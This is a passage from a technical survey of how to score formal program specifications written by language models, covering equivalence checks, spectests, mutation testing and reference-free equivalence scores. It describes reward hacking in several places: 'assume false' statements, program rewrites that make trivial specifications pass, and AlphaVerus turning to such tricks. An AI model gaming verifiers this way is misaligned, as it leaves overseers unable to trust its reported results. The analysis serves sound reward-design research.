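One problem asks for the sum of two integers. The reference specification requires that result - x - y = 0, which avoids giving away the implementation. A model wrote result = x + y. To prove the two equivalent, one assumes each equation in turn and derives the other by rearranging it. For most problems the proof is much harder. Thakur and colleagues gave several models from 2024 and 2025 ten minutes per problem, and the best result was three of 161 specifications proved equivalent. No system completed both stages on more than one problem.

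Newer models do far better. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, with longer time limits and tools for working in Lean. Over three runs with different prompts, Claude proved equivalence on 67 problems and completed both stages on up to 59. Most of the remaining failures came from the reference specifications.

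Ye and colleagues had already objected that CLEVER's scoring relies on a sound and complete reference for every problem. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. People had written the references by hand, spending an average of 25 minutes writing each one and another 15 reviewing it. In 21 cases, the reference misread the description. In 48, the writer had made a mistake that is easy to make in the Lean language, such as leaving out parentheses that change a formula's meaning.

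Writing a program to match a reference does not reliably reveal such errors. Claude proved implementations correct against 34 of the flawed entries, including 13 of the 17 whose error made the reference weaker and 21 of the other 64. A program can easily satisfy a reference that is too weak, so the proof succeeds without exposing the error.

An equivalence check also rejects good specifications even when the reference is sound, because descriptions often leave details open. In Claude's first run, 22 specifications differed from the reference although Claude judged both to be defensible readings of the description. Fifteen of them were stronger than the reference and would have passed a one-way comparison. Most of these disagreements were about inputs at the edge of what the description covers, such as empty lists or negative numbers. To address this ambiguity, Sosso and colleagues asked Claude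 for up to four readings of each of the 105 problems where its second run had not matched the reference. Of the 290 specifications it wrote, only 15 proved equivalent to the reference.

The theorem also holds when no program can satisfy either specification, even if the two disagree on some inputs. A common error in CLEVER's references is to write "and" where "implies" was needed. For Max, this would give "the array is non-empty and the result is its largest element". That statement is false for an empty array whatever the program returns, so no program satisfies the specification on all inputs, and any other impossible specification counts as equivalent to it. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications separately on each input, so that an impossible requirement on one input cannot hide disagreements on the others. Another option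 is to require a working implementation for each specification.

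## How can tests score the strength of a specification?

The subset reward scores a specification that lacks one clause the same as "ensures true". Tests can give partial credit instead. A specification either allows or excludes each input-output pair, so one can estimate its strength by testing it on several pairs.

A positive test pairs an input with its correct output, and the specification must accept it. A negative test pairs an input with a wrong output, and the specification should reject it. For example, if Max is given the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], an output of 5 makes a positive test and an output of 100 makes a negative one.

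Neither positive nor negative tests are enough alone, because "ensures true" passes every positive test and "ensures false" passes every negative one. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), an evaluation of model-written specifications, therefore reports the two pass rates separately as well as their average. The average alone would give both of these useless specifications 50%.

Leaving out the negative tests can make a model look much better than it is. In *Verus-SpecGym*, GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications passed all the positive tests on 77% of 581 problems, but on only 58% when they also had to reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. The drop was smaller for Claude Opus 4.6 (from 59% to 51%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (from 82% to 78%).

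### Lahiri's scores and their use as a filter

Lahiri proposed using the Dafny verifier to run such tests. For each test, the tool replaces the method's body with code that fixes the input and assigns the output. Dafny then tries to prove that the specification holds. The proof should succeed when the output is correct. The tool then alters the output in up to five ways, such as by flipping a Boolean or dropping an element from an array. The completeness score is the share of altered outputs for which the proof fails.

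One of the methods returns the elements that two arrays share. GPT-4 wrote a specification that required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and allowed no duplicates. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], a correct result is [4, 5]. The specification rejects [6] but accepts the incomplete results [4] and [5], because it does not require the result to contain every shared element. It scored 0.6, although people had labelled it strong.

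Counting a failed proof as a rejection is risky, since Dafny may have missed a proof that exists. Lahiri argues that this is unlikely, because Dafny has already proved that the same specification accepts the correct output, and the two proofs differ in only one value. But the method depends on that earlier proof succeeding, which can be hard even for concrete values. For example, to confirm that 97 is prime, the solver has to consider every possible divisor up to 96.

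Partly for this reason, and partly because its parser was simple, the tool could handle only 64 of 153 specifications. With a few exceptions, those that people had labeled strong scored above 0.66 and those labeled weak scored below. At least three of the exceptions were due to wrong labels, including the one for the shared-elements method. Running the positive tests also exposed mistakes in the tests, one of which gave the cube of 5 as 25.

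*Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used these scores to select training data. Its system, SAFE, trains a model to write proofs for Verus and needs specifications worth proving. SAFE kept a specification if it accepted at least 80% of the correct outputs and rejected at least 60% of the altered ones. The programs had about three tests each, and with three tests a specification had to accept all three correct outputs and reject at least two of the three altered ones.

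Chen and colleagues deliberately set a low bar for rejection because they wanted specifications that would give the model practice at writing proofs, and complete ones would have been too hard for it early on. In the last round, the filter kept 19,017 of 117,759 specifications.

Filtering the specifications made a large difference to how many programs the model could prove. Before the last round of training, the model proved 42.45% of 139 benchmark programs on its first attempt. Training on filtered specifications in the last round raised this to 43.17%, while training on unfiltered ones lowered it to 30.22%. Another model, trained on an unfiltered sample, proved 17.27%, but it had only one round of training data, so comparing it with the final model overstates the effect of filtering.

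The likely reason is that weak specifications have trivial proofs. In one example, a method computes a greatest common divisor, but its specification requires only that the result be positive. The loop invariants in its proof simply repeat the precondition.

### How SpecRL builds its tests

Huang and colleagues used the rejection rate as a training reward. They built their negative tests, which they call spectests, before training from annotated Dafny programs that Yan and colleagues had released. The reward needs no positive tests, because Dafny accepts a program only after proving that the specification allows every output the program produces.

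For each program, the pipeline picks one method and combines its precondition and postcondition into a predicate, which is a function that returns true or false:

SpecCheck(x, y) = Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y)

This is the condition for a pair to belong to ⟦S⟧, so the tests can also catch preconditions that are too narrow. The predicate has to compile because the tests run it as ordinary code instead of relying on a proof from the verifier.

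A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then proposes inputs that should cover different paths through the program and edge cases, including inputs that the precondition excludes. The pipeline runs the program on each input and records the output, so the correct answers come from the program rather than the language model.

DeepSeek-V3 next replaces each output with a plausible wrong one, preferably one that a weak postcondition would still accept. Because the method is deterministic, the program never produces any other output for that input. If the code for a test fails to compile or run, the model receives the error message and tries to fix the code.

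The pipeline runs the finished tests against the program's existing specification, which may be weak. GPT-5.1 judges from the results whether wrong behaviour could still go undetected, such as an error on an edge case that no test covers. If so, the pipeline adds that gap to the prompts and generates another suite. It keeps whichever suite has the lower rejection rate under the existing specification.

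Although training will reward a higher rate, it makes sense to choose the suite with the lower one. If the existing specification already rejects a test, every stronger specification rejects it too, so that test adds no extra reward for an improvement. The useful tests for training are the wrong outputs that the existing specification accepts.

However, if the suite contained only such tests, the existing specification and every weaker one would score zero, and the reward could not distinguish between them. The suite therefore also needs some easier tests.

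In spectests, the program's output counts as the correct answer even when a bug produced it, whereas Lahiri's tests come with the task and reflect what its author wanted.

### Scoring specifications of Max

Huang and colleagues publish four spectests for Max. Three use the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], with the wrong outputs 14 (the sum of the elements), 100 and 3. The fourth gives 99 for an empty array, where the program returns -1.

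| Specification of Max | 14 | 100 | 3 | 99 for [] | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| non-empty array; result at least every element | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts | 1/4 |
| the same, and the result is in the array | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts | 3/4 |
| all three "ensures" clauses, no precondition | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | 4/4 |

The tests show that the second specification is stronger than the first, which the subset reward with a complete reference does not. They also show that "the result is at least zero" is weak, because it rejects none of the four wrong outputs even though it passes a ban on vacuous clauses.

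How much a clause adds to the score depends on the tests. Requiring the result to be in the array adds two rejections, because two of the wrong outputs are numbers that the array doesn't contain. Covering the empty array adds only one, because only one test uses it. With different tests, the second clause could add more rejections than the first.

### The reward

The reward has four parts, and an output must pass each stage to reach the next.

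| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| The output contains a usable Dafny file | 0.05 |
| The file compiles | 0.15 |
| Dafny verifies it | 0.30 |
| The specification rejects spectests | 0.50 × rejection rate |

An output that compiles but fails verification therefore gets 0.20. The three specifications of Max above get 0.625, 0.875 and 1 if Dafny accepts them.

Besides banning vacuous clauses, Huang and colleagues give zero reward, regardless of these stages, to any output that contains an "assume" statement or changes the program. An "assume" statement makes Dafny accept a claim without proof. After "assume false", Dafny can prove anything, including a false specification that rejects every test.

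Changing the program would work just as well. A model could replace the body of Max with "return -1" and add the postcondition that the result equals -1. Dafny would accept this, and the specification would reject all four spectests because none of their wrong outputs is -1. Without the rule, the change would earn the full reward of 1.

Even under these rules, weak specifications can earn higher rewards than stronger ones. In the group of eight in which Dafny accepts two weak specifications and rejects six stronger ones, suppose the weak ones reject one spectest in four. They then get 0.625 and the stronger ones get 0.20. The weak ones' advantage is still +1.73, because the tests cannot raise the reward of a strong specification that fails verification.

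The tests start to matter once a strong specification passes. Suppose Dafny accepts one of the six, and it is complete:

| Outputs | Advantage without spectests | Advantage with spectests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 complete, accepted | +1.29 | +2.07 |
| 2 weak, accepted | +1.29 | +0.76 |
| 5 strong, rejected | −0.77 | −0.72 |

Training now reinforces the complete specification more strongly than the weak ones, but it still makes the weak ones more likely than before. The weak specifications would have a negative advantage only if at least four of the six strong ones passed.

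The same calculation works for average rewards. Assume that every output compiles, and let the weak specification pass verification with probability p and the complete one with probability q. Their average rewards are:

```
weak:      0.20 + p × (0.30 + 0.50 × 1/4) = 0.20 + 0.425p
complete:  0.20 + q × (0.30 + 0.50)       = 0.20 + 0.80q
```

With spectests, the complete specification gets the higher average reward if q is greater than about 0.53p, meaning that the model proves it more than about half as often as the weak one. With a verification reward alone, q would have to exceed p. Spectests therefore partly compensate for the harder proofs.

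### Removing parts of the reward

Huang and colleagues tested the parts of the reward on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, which Yan and colleagues had already fine-tuned on Dafny. One run left out the spectests. Another left out verification, so an output could earn the test reward even if Dafny did not accept it. They evaluated the models on 232 DafnyComp programs not used for training, sampling eight outputs for each program.

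| Training | Verified | Average rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 1.72% | 17.80% |
| Full reward | 4.42% | 22.24% |
| Without spectests | 4.15% | 19.11% |
| Without verification | 1.56% | 29.42% |

Removing the spectests lowered the average rejection rate by about three percentage points but hardly affected verification. Dafny accepted 77 of the 1,856 outputs, compared with 82 under the full reward. Huang and colleagues suggest that stronger specifications help verification because calling methods rely on them. That is plausible for DafnyComp's chained functions, but a difference of five outputs is too small to show it.

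The average rejection rate includes outputs that Dafny does not accept, and counts those that fail to compile as zero. Under the full reward, Dafny accepted only 4.42% of outputs, so accepted outputs contributed at most 4.42 points of the 22.24-point average. At least four fifths of the average therefore came from specifications that Dafny did not accept.

Training with the full reward also raised the share of outputs that compiled, from 66.33% for the fine-tuned model to 78.02%. Dividing the average rejection rate over all outputs by this share gives the average among outputs that compiled, which rose only from 26.8% to 28.5%.

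For the run without spectests, the same calculation gives about 24.5%, assuming that 78% of its outputs also compiled. Huang and colleagues report only that compilation rates were similar across the trained models. On this estimate, that run's small gain over fine-tuning came entirely from more outputs compiling, and the specifications that compiled were slightly weaker than before. This fits what Yan and colleagues saw with a verification reward, but it is only suggestive, because the extra outputs that compiled may have been for harder programs.

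### Why removing verification raised the score

The run without verification had by far the highest rejection rate, but Dafny accepted only 29 of its outputs, three fewer than it accepted from the model before this training. Huang and colleagues suggest that the run's specifications may match the programs' behaviour better but are rarely provable.

Many of them could instead be false. For example, the postcondition that Max always returns -1 is false for every non-empty array, but it rejects all four spectests. Under the full reward, it would get only 0.20 because Dafny would reject it. Without the verification stage, it would get 0.70, the most that any specification could earn in that run.

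Chen and colleagues saw something similar in the specifications that SAFE generated. One large cluster rejected every altered output, for a completeness score of 100%, but also rejected every correct output. SAFE's positive tests removed these specifications. The evaluation of the 1.5B model had no positive tests, so its rejection rate could reflect strong specifications or false ones. Running the recorded correct outputs through the same predicates would help to show which.

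### Costs and limits

The tests cost little compared with the training. Huang and colleagues spent about $250 to build 58,256 spectests for roughly 5,000 programs, about a dozen each, while training took about 3,160 GPU-hours. They built each program's tests once and reused them whenever the model wrote a new specification for that program.

A dozen tests can still miss a serious weakness. Suppose a specification of Max requires -1 for an empty array, and otherwise requires the result to be in the array and at least as large as its last element. The program satisfies this specification, and the specification rejects all four spectests because the last element of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] is also the largest. But for [5, 1, 2] it accepts 2 as the maximum. It would still earn the full reward of 1, so training on that reward would not favor a stronger specification.

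More tests would help, though with diminishing returns. *Verus-SpecGym* uses an average of 55 wrong outputs and 21 invalid inputs per problem, and finds that additional tests increasingly catch failures that other tests have already caught. A finite test suite can show that a specification is weak but cannot prove that it is complete. The certificates that Silva and colleagues produce can prove a specification either complete or incomplete, when their tool finds one.

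Spectests also work only for deterministic methods. If a program can return either of two outputs, a sound specification must accept both, even though a particular run returns only one. Even for a deterministic program, the tests may penalize a specification that intentionally allows more than one output. For example, Lahiri accepts either [4, 5] or [5, 4] from the method for shared elements. If the program always returns [4, 5], a spectest could treat [5, 4] as wrong and push the model to specify an order that nobody cares about.

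The predicate must also be executable. Dafny specifications can use "ghost" functions, which exist only for verification, or make claims about all integers, which no program could check one by one. Huang and colleagues had to leave out 17.0% of the programs in their main source of training data because the existing specifications could not run. This restriction probably also affects what the model learns to write, since a specification that cannot run gets no credit for rejecting tests.

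Having the verifier check the tests, as Lahiri did, would avoid this restriction but take longer. On ten programs, Huang and colleagues found that checking the tests took an average of 7.7 seconds with the verifier and just under one second by running them. This eightfold difference is a rough estimate, because the verifier was about twice as slow on five simpler programs and 14 times as slow on five from DafnyComp. The delay would add up in training. A run with 4,396 programs, eight samples per program and 20 passes through the data produces about 700,000 outputs, although only the verified ones are tested.

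The verifier can also fail on facts that are easy to check by running code. Silva and colleagues note that Dafny may run out of resources trying to prove that a particular list of 100 elements is sorted, which a compiled program can check directly. When Ye and colleagues compared tests with full proofs in Lean, 51.0% of o4-mini's specifications passed tests for soundness and completeness, but the two automated provers they tried could prove these properties for only 3.7% and 1.6%. Some of this difference may come from flawed specifications that the tests missed.

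*Verus-SpecGym* combines the two methods. It first has the verifier try to prove that a specification accepts or rejects a test, and runs the specification as code only if neither proof succeeds. This can handle some specifications that cannot run and some tests that the verifier cannot decide, but a training run would still spend compute on the failed proof attempts.

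## What can mutated programs and mutated specifications reveal?

A spectest replaces a single output with a wrong one, while mutation testing makes a small change to the program, which can alter the output on many inputs. Software engineers use mutation testing to judge test suites by counting how many of the introduced faults the tests catch. For verified code, the specification takes the place of the tests, and the verifier checks whether each changed program still satisfies it.

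One can also keep the program and alter the specification. Altered programs and altered specifications are both called mutants. Mutating the program shows whether the specification would reject a faulty implementation, while mutating the specification shows whether a clause could be tightened, loosened or dropped without changing the outcome of verification or testing.

### A faulty version of Max

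Take the specification of Max that requires only a result at least as large as every element. Its proof doesn't need the invariant about membership, so suppose the model left that out. Now change one line of the loop:

```
if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }        // original
if a[i] > m { m := a[i] + 1; }    // mutant
```

The mutant survives, meaning Dafny accepts it, because a number one higher than the largest element so far is still at least as large as all of them. Dafny rejects it under the full specification, and no extra invariant could make it verify, since the result is not always in the array.

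A surviving mutant only hints that the specification is weak until we find an input on which it differs from the original. On [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], this mutant returns 5, just as Max does, because its result overshoots to 5 when it reaches the 4 and doesn't change after that. But on [1, 4], it returns 5 instead of 4. Silva and colleagues produce certificates of weakness, each consisting of a mutant that verifies and an input on which it differs from the original.

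The same kind of edit has exposed a weakness in the specification of IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. Silva and colleagues recount that researchers disabled the code that discards duplicate requests. The system still verified because its specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once.

### How many faults Dafny specifications catch

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) presents a tool that makes such edits automatically. The tool has 40 mutation operators, each a rule for one kind of edit, such as replacing one comparison with another or deleting a statement. Thirty came from tools for other programming languages. The other ten reverse bug fixes found by reading 1,475 commits, from Dafny projects, whose messages suggested a fix.

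The tool generated 118,458 mutants from 794 Dafny programs. A program's mutation score is the share of its mutants that Dafny rejects, excluding those that are invalid or time out. The average score was 82%, but even one surviving mutant can reveal a serious gap in the specification.

Most surviving mutants do not reveal a weak specification. Amaral and colleagues picked 24 files at random and spent eight hours inspecting the 284 survivors in methods that had postconditions. Of these, 77 traced back to five weak specifications, 157 behaved exactly like the original program, and 50 remained unclear. One of the five weak specifications was for a method that returns the elements two arrays share. Dafny accepted a mutant that always returned an empty list because it lacked the code that adds elements to the result.

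The score is also a poor guide in hard cases. Silva and colleagues had 324 methods that their tool could score but not certify, and they later checked by other means whether each specification determined a single output. Of the 72 specifications that did, 61 scored below 100% because some mutants behaved like the original program. Another 21 specifications were weak but scored 100% because none of the tool's edits produced a program that verified. Researchers have used a similar rate to measure the completeness of Java specifications, and Silva and colleagues class that as a heuristic too.

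### Tightening and loosening the clauses of Max

Suppose a specification of Max has the usual clauses for non-empty arrays but, for an empty array, requires only that the result be at most 0. Each row changes one clause and leaves the program unchanged.

| Change to the specification | Dafny | Why |
|---|---|---|
| `m <= 0` becomes `m < 0` for an empty array | accepts | Max returns -1 |
| `m <= 0` becomes `m == 0` for an empty array | rejects | Max never returns 0 there |
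| `a[k] <= m` becomes `a[k] < m` | rejects | the largest element equals m |
| the clause about empty arrays is deleted | accepts | a weaker postcondition is still true |

The top row is the informative one. Its new clause is stronger than the old one and still true, so the original specification allowed an output (0 for an empty array) that the program never produces. The developer decides whether that matters.

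Deleting a clause from a postcondition can reveal gaps in the tests. If the rejection rate on a set of spectests stays the same after the deletion, either the remaining clauses imply the deleted one or the tests don't cover what it guaranteed. The deletion reveals nothing about the program, because a program that satisfies the original postcondition also satisfies the weaker one.

Preconditions are tested in the opposite direction, by weakening them. If the full specification of Max also had `requires a.Length > 0`, Dafny would still accept the program with that line deleted, which shows that the precondition excluded empty arrays unnecessarily.

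*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) automated this procedure for Dafny. The tool makes one edit at a time and filters the results in three steps. For a postcondition, it first discards any mutant that Dafny can prove is implied by the original, since such a mutant is no stronger. It then discards mutants that make the specification vacuous. Finally, it verifies the whole program again with each remaining mutant. It arranges the survivors by strength, so a developer needs to read only the strongest in each group.

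Goldweber and colleagues tested the tool on six small specifications with planted bugs, each paired with a correct and an incorrect implementation. Useful mutants survived for all but one. They also applied the tool to large verified systems, and it led to confirmed bugs in two of them. In one of the two, a verified file server, the specification would have allowed an implementation to return an error every time.

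Of the 61 mutants that survived, Goldweber and colleagues judged 13 to be false alarms, meaning that the specification was loose on purpose. That rate looks low partly because many of the specifications had planted bugs. All 13 came from three real systems, which had only 25 surviving mutants between them.

Goldweber and colleagues chose to mutate specifications because they are shorter than programs, and because a verifier can often establish which of two logical formulas is stronger. But editing existing clauses is a poor way to find a missing one. If a specification of Max says only that the result is at least as large as every element, every other comparison that could replace `<=` makes the clause false. Dafny rejects all of these mutations, so none of them reveals the missing requirement that the result be in the array, though the mutated program with `a[i] + 1` does.

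### Rejections that say nothing about the specification

A program mutant keeps the original's proof annotations, and Dafny may reject it because those annotations no longer fit. Here are four mutants of Max, each tried with three sets of specifications and annotations. The bounds invariant is the line `1 <= i <= a.Length`.

| Mutant | `ensures true`, bounds invariant only | `ensures true`, all three invariants | Full specification, all three invariants |
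|---|---|---|---|
| returns 0 for an empty array | survives | survives | rejected |
| `a[i] > m` becomes `a[i] < m` | survives | rejected | rejected |
| `a[i] > m` becomes `a[i] >= m` | survives | survives | survives |
| the loop starts at 0 instead of 1 | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Mutation score | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |

The last two mutants return the same result as Max on every array. Replacing `>` with `>=` only makes the program sometimes overwrite m with an equal value, so this mutant survives even the complete specification and keeps that specification's score below 100%. Starting the loop at 0 only adds a comparison of the first element with itself, but the invariant requires i to be at least 1, so Dafny rejects this mutant whatever the postcondition.

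The second row is more worrying for a training reward. With `<`, the program finds the smallest element, which "ensures true" allows. But Dafny rejects the mutant if the model has kept the invariant that m is at least as large as every element so far. A vacuous specification therefore doubles its score through an invariant it doesn't need. A model rewarded for its mutation score could learn to add invariants and assertions that describe the code closely but guarantee nothing to callers.

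Amaral and colleagues avoid this problem by counting loop invariants as part of the specification. This suits a developer who wants to know whether any annotation would catch a mistake, but it does not measure strength. Invariants can also interfere with tests that mutate the specification. When Goldweber and colleagues paired a buggy sorting specification with a correct program, no mutant survived, because the program's extra loop invariants made the proofs fail. The same specification produced a surviving mutant when paired with an incorrect program.

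Equivalent mutants, which behave like the original, waste a developer's time but might do less damage in training. If one survives for every answer in a GRPO group, it lowers all their scores by the same factor. If the mutation score is the whole reward, this wouldn't change the advantages, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. An equivalent mutant that Dafny rejects for some answers and accepts for others would add noise, because the difference would come from the annotations.

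Running the mutants avoids both problems. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) mutate the standard solutions to 164 programming problems and run the mutants. When a mutant's output differs from the correct one, they record the input and the wrong output as a negative test, with ten tests per problem. Mutants that behave like the original never produce a test, and the tests don't depend on the invariants.

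Applying this to the table leaves two wrong outputs: 0 for an empty array, and 1 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. The full specification rejects both, while "ensures true" rejects neither, no matter how many invariants are added to it. The result is close to a spectest, except that the wrong output comes from a faulty program rather than a language model.

### The cost of a verifier call for every mutant

A program with a hundred mutants needs up to a hundred extra verifier calls. Amaral and colleagues' tool took an average of 22 minutes per file, though half the files took between 2 and 13 minutes. Large systems take much longer. Goldweber and colleagues needed 191 minutes on a cluster of 21 servers to process 110 mutants of one specification, because they had to verify the entire system again for each mutant that the early filters didn't remove.

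Silva and colleagues reduced the work by choosing operators that find many weaknesses with few mutants. They added nine operators to the original 40 and measured all 49 on a sample of 491 methods. Twelve operators, producing 22.7% of the mutants, found every weakness the full set found. On methods outside the sample, those twelve certified 91.6% of the 2,841 weak specifications as weak.

Even so, the tool used 58 hours of processing on 3,910 methods, averaging about 53 seconds each. At that rate, checking all 700,000 outputs in a training run like the spectests example would take roughly 10,000 hours. Only outputs that Dafny accepts would need the check, though, and the work is easy to split among processors.

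A version that needs much less computation uses one mutant per program, made by replacing the whole body with a default return value, such as 0 for a number. On the sample of 491 methods, this operator exposed 73% of the weak specifications that all the operators exposed, with 0.6% of the mutants. Many weak specifications are evidently very weak. As a reward, however, this test would be too easy to satisfy. For Max, it would catch "the result is at least zero", because returning 0 satisfies that specification. It would miss "the result is at least every element", which is also weak, because returning 0 violates it on [3].

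### Asking a model to find the wrong program

Mutation operators make edits without using the specification. *AlphaVerus* uses a more directed search. It translates Dafny programs into Verus and reuses successful translations as examples in later prompts, so a weak specification can spread to later translations. To filter out weak specifications, it prompts a language model, called the exploit model, to satisfy each translated specification with a simple and often trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If Verus accepts any of the 32 attempts, the system discards the translation.

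The exploit model writes its own proof annotations with each attempt, so old invariants can't interfere with the proof. It can also target whatever the specification leaves open, which mutation might need several coordinated edits to reach. Successful exploits become examples for later rounds. By the end, the system had collected 579 specification-exploit pairs and kept 247 translated programs.

Discarding a specification because a simple program satisfies it can be a mistake, though, since the correct program may also be simple, as when the task is to add two integers. An input on which the simple program and the original program disagree would justify discarding the specification, as it does for mutants. Failing to find an exploit is also weak evidence that none exists, since a better model might have found one.

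The experiments do not show how much the exploit model contributes. *AlphaVerus* reports a run on 100 programs without any of its filters. The system soon learned to get its translations accepted with "assume (false)". A list of forbidden statements catches this without an exploit model. When the system could no longer use that trick, it turned to others, including trivial specifications.

Silva and colleagues' automatic tool left 340 methods without a certificate. They solved four by hand and gave the other 336 to a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 5, which could write either a proof that the specification allowed only one output or a different program with an input that exposed the difference. The agent produced a valid certificate for every one, at an average cost of $0.27. Of the 340 methods, 268 turned out to have weak specifications. Dafny and a separate validator checked each certificate,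 so a mistake by the agent could not produce a wrong label. This approach would be expensive for training because every new specification needs a new search.

### Mutants as a training reward

These projects use mutants to find bugs, label benchmarks or filter examples. None trains a model by rewarding it for specifications that reject mutated programs, or for specifications that cannot be improved by mutating them into stricter ones. The closest evidence comes from models trained to write unit tests, which are short checks that run a program on a chosen input and compare the result with an expected one.

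In *MIST-RL*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed that generating more tests soon stops helping. When CodeRM-8B, an existing test-writing model, produced 20 tests per problem, the first five or so caught over 85% of the mutants that the full set caught. They therefore trained an 8B model with GRPO to write tests one after another, and rewarded each test only for mutants that the earlier ones had missed. A valid test that caught no new mutants received a penalty that grew with the length of the sequence.

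| Model, on HumanEval+ | Mutants caught | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the starting model | 29.2% | 2.3 |
| CodeRM-8B | 45.5% | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.7% | 5.1 |
| MIST-RL | 74.0% | 6.1 |

The trained model caught far more mutants than CodeRM-8B with fewer tests. But Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ockhamareto* that rewarding tests one at a time still lets a suite grow too long, because the model can keep adding tests as long as each one catches something, however little. Their model writes the whole suite at once. Most of its reward is the suite's mutation score, and a suite gets a bonus for brevity only if no other suite in its GRPO group beats it on either the score or the number of tests and at least matches it on the other. They also credit each test for the mutants it is the first to catch.

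On a benchmark of functions chosen to avoid leaked training data, their 4B model caught 49.9% of mutants with an average of 2.6 tests, while MIST-RL caught 31.3% with 4.7. The 4B model's first test alone caught 33.3%. An untrained 27B model caught 30.5%, so training with the reward helped more than using a much larger model.

These results show that a model can learn from mutants to make finer distinctions between correct and faulty programs. They are weaker evidence that it could learn to write strong specifications. A strict test may fail because the model predicted the wrong output, but unlike a strong specification, it never needs a proof. Mutants, like spectests, can't help with a specification that Dafny rejects. Running a test on a mutant also takes much less compute than verifying the mutant.

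The lesson about redundancy applies only partly to specifications. They can fill up with useless clauses, like the fifteen trivial ones for the game board, and a reward for newly caught mutants would give those clauses no credit. The reward could credit each clause for the mutants that survive when it is removed. But a penalty for clauses that catch nothing new would depend heavily on which mutants are used. If none of them changed what Max does with an empty array, the clause requiring -1 would look redundant, and the model would learn to leave it out.

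## Can a specification be scored against its own program, without a reference?

With VeriEquivBench, Zeng and colleagues introduced an equivalence score that needs only the program and its own specification. No one has to write a reference specification, and the score avoids the limits of spectests, which sample only a few inputs, and of mutants, which need many verifier calls. The program and specification earn the score only if Dafny completes two proofs. The first is the usual one, that the program satisfies its specification. For the second, a script generates an extra method that takes an arbitrary output satisfying the specification and asserts that it equals the program's output.

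### The larger of two integers

Zeng and colleagues demonstrate this with a method that returns the larger of two integers. The version below calls it Max2, to keep it apart from the array method Max, and renames the variables in the check:

```
method Max2(a: int, b: int) returns (max: int)
  ensures max >= a
{
  if a >= b { max := a; } else { max := b; }
}

method CheckMax2(a: int, b: int)
{
  var y: int := *;           // any integer
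  assume y >= a;             // that satisfies the specification
  var result := Max2(a, b);
  assert result == y;
}
```

Dafny accepts Max2 because the larger of a and b is at least a. It rejects the assertion in the check because y could be, for example, 7 when the inputs are 1 and 4.

Dafny does not compare that 7 with the 4 that the body returns. As with any other call, it uses only the specification of Max2, so all it knows about the result is that it is at least 1. It would have to prove that two unknown integers, both at least 1, are equal. The longer script that Zeng and colleagues print for another method has the same form, and Silva and colleagues read the check in the same way. In general, Dafny has to prove:

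Pre(x) ∧ Post(x, y) ∧ Post(x, y′) ⇒ y = y′

In other words, the specification allows at most one output for each input that meets the precondition.

On its own, this second proof doesn't depend on the code, although Zeng and colleagues describe it as showing that the specification implies the code. If the body of Max2 were just "max := a", the result of the check would be the same. The first proof connects the specification to the code by showing that the specification allows the program's output. If the specification allows only one output, that must be the program's output. One advantage is that the second proof requires no reasoning about the program's loops.

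| Postcondition of Max2 | Outputs allowed for 1 and 4 | First proof | Second proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least a | 1 or more | succeeds | fails |
| at least a and at least b | 4 or more | succeeds | fails |
| equal to a or b | 1 or 4 | succeeds | fails |
| all of these | 4 | succeeds | succeeds |
| `ensures false` | none | fails | succeeds |

### Inputs that the precondition excludes

The generated method also assumes the precondition, so the check covers only inputs that satisfy it. No input satisfies "requires false", so both proofs succeed and this vacuous specification receives the equivalence score.

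The "assert false" test that Silva and colleagues use would catch this, but not a precondition that a few inputs satisfy. Consider this specification of the array method Max:

```
requires a.Length == 0
ensures m == -1
```

An empty array satisfies the precondition, so Dafny cannot prove "assert false". The specification allows exactly one output for that array, and Max returns it. Dafny can verify the program without any loop invariants, because execution never reaches the loop when the array is empty. The specification therefore earns the full score but guarantees nothing about non-empty arrays. It is far from complete by Huang and colleagues' definition, which also counts excluded inputs.

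Zeng and colleagues describe no formal test for preconditions that are too narrow. They rely on a second stage, in which Grok 4 translates the specification back into English and Claude 4 scores the result against the original task from 0 to 100. The comparison prompt explicitly covers input constraints. They instruct Grok 4 to describe the problem solved by the simplest program that would satisfy the specification, so a loose specification should produce a visibly trivial task.

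In one test, they deleted the clauses of a specification that required consecutive rooms on a museum route to be connected. The translation described a task that ignored connections, and the judge gave it 30. But the evidence for this stage is thin. Two of the other printed judgements discuss a different problem from the one in the example, probably because of a mix-up in the listings. Using this stage as a reward would also bring back a language model's opinion, which the formal score was meant to replace.

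### Correct specifications that allow several answers

Suppose a method searches a sorted array for a key and returns the position of a match, or -1 if there is none. For the key 2 in [1, 2, 2, 3], positions 1 and 2 are both correct. A specification that allows either one fails the second proof, even if it doesn't matter which position the method returns.

Zeng and colleagues illustrate their pipeline with binary search. The English description in their example requires only "the index of an element equal to the key". A specification that required just this would fail their check unless its precondition ruled out repeated keys. If it allowed repeated keys, it would have to state which match the program returns. That depends on where the midpoints fall, so the specification would have to describe the algorithm.

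They classify such specifications as ambiguous. One example, from DafnySynthesis, collects the even numbers in an array. Its specification requires every number in the result to be even and to come from the array, and every even number in the array to appear in the result. For [2, 4], the specification allows [4, 2] and [2, 2, 4] as well as [2, 4]. Many users would want to exclude the repeated 2, and some would also want to keep the order.

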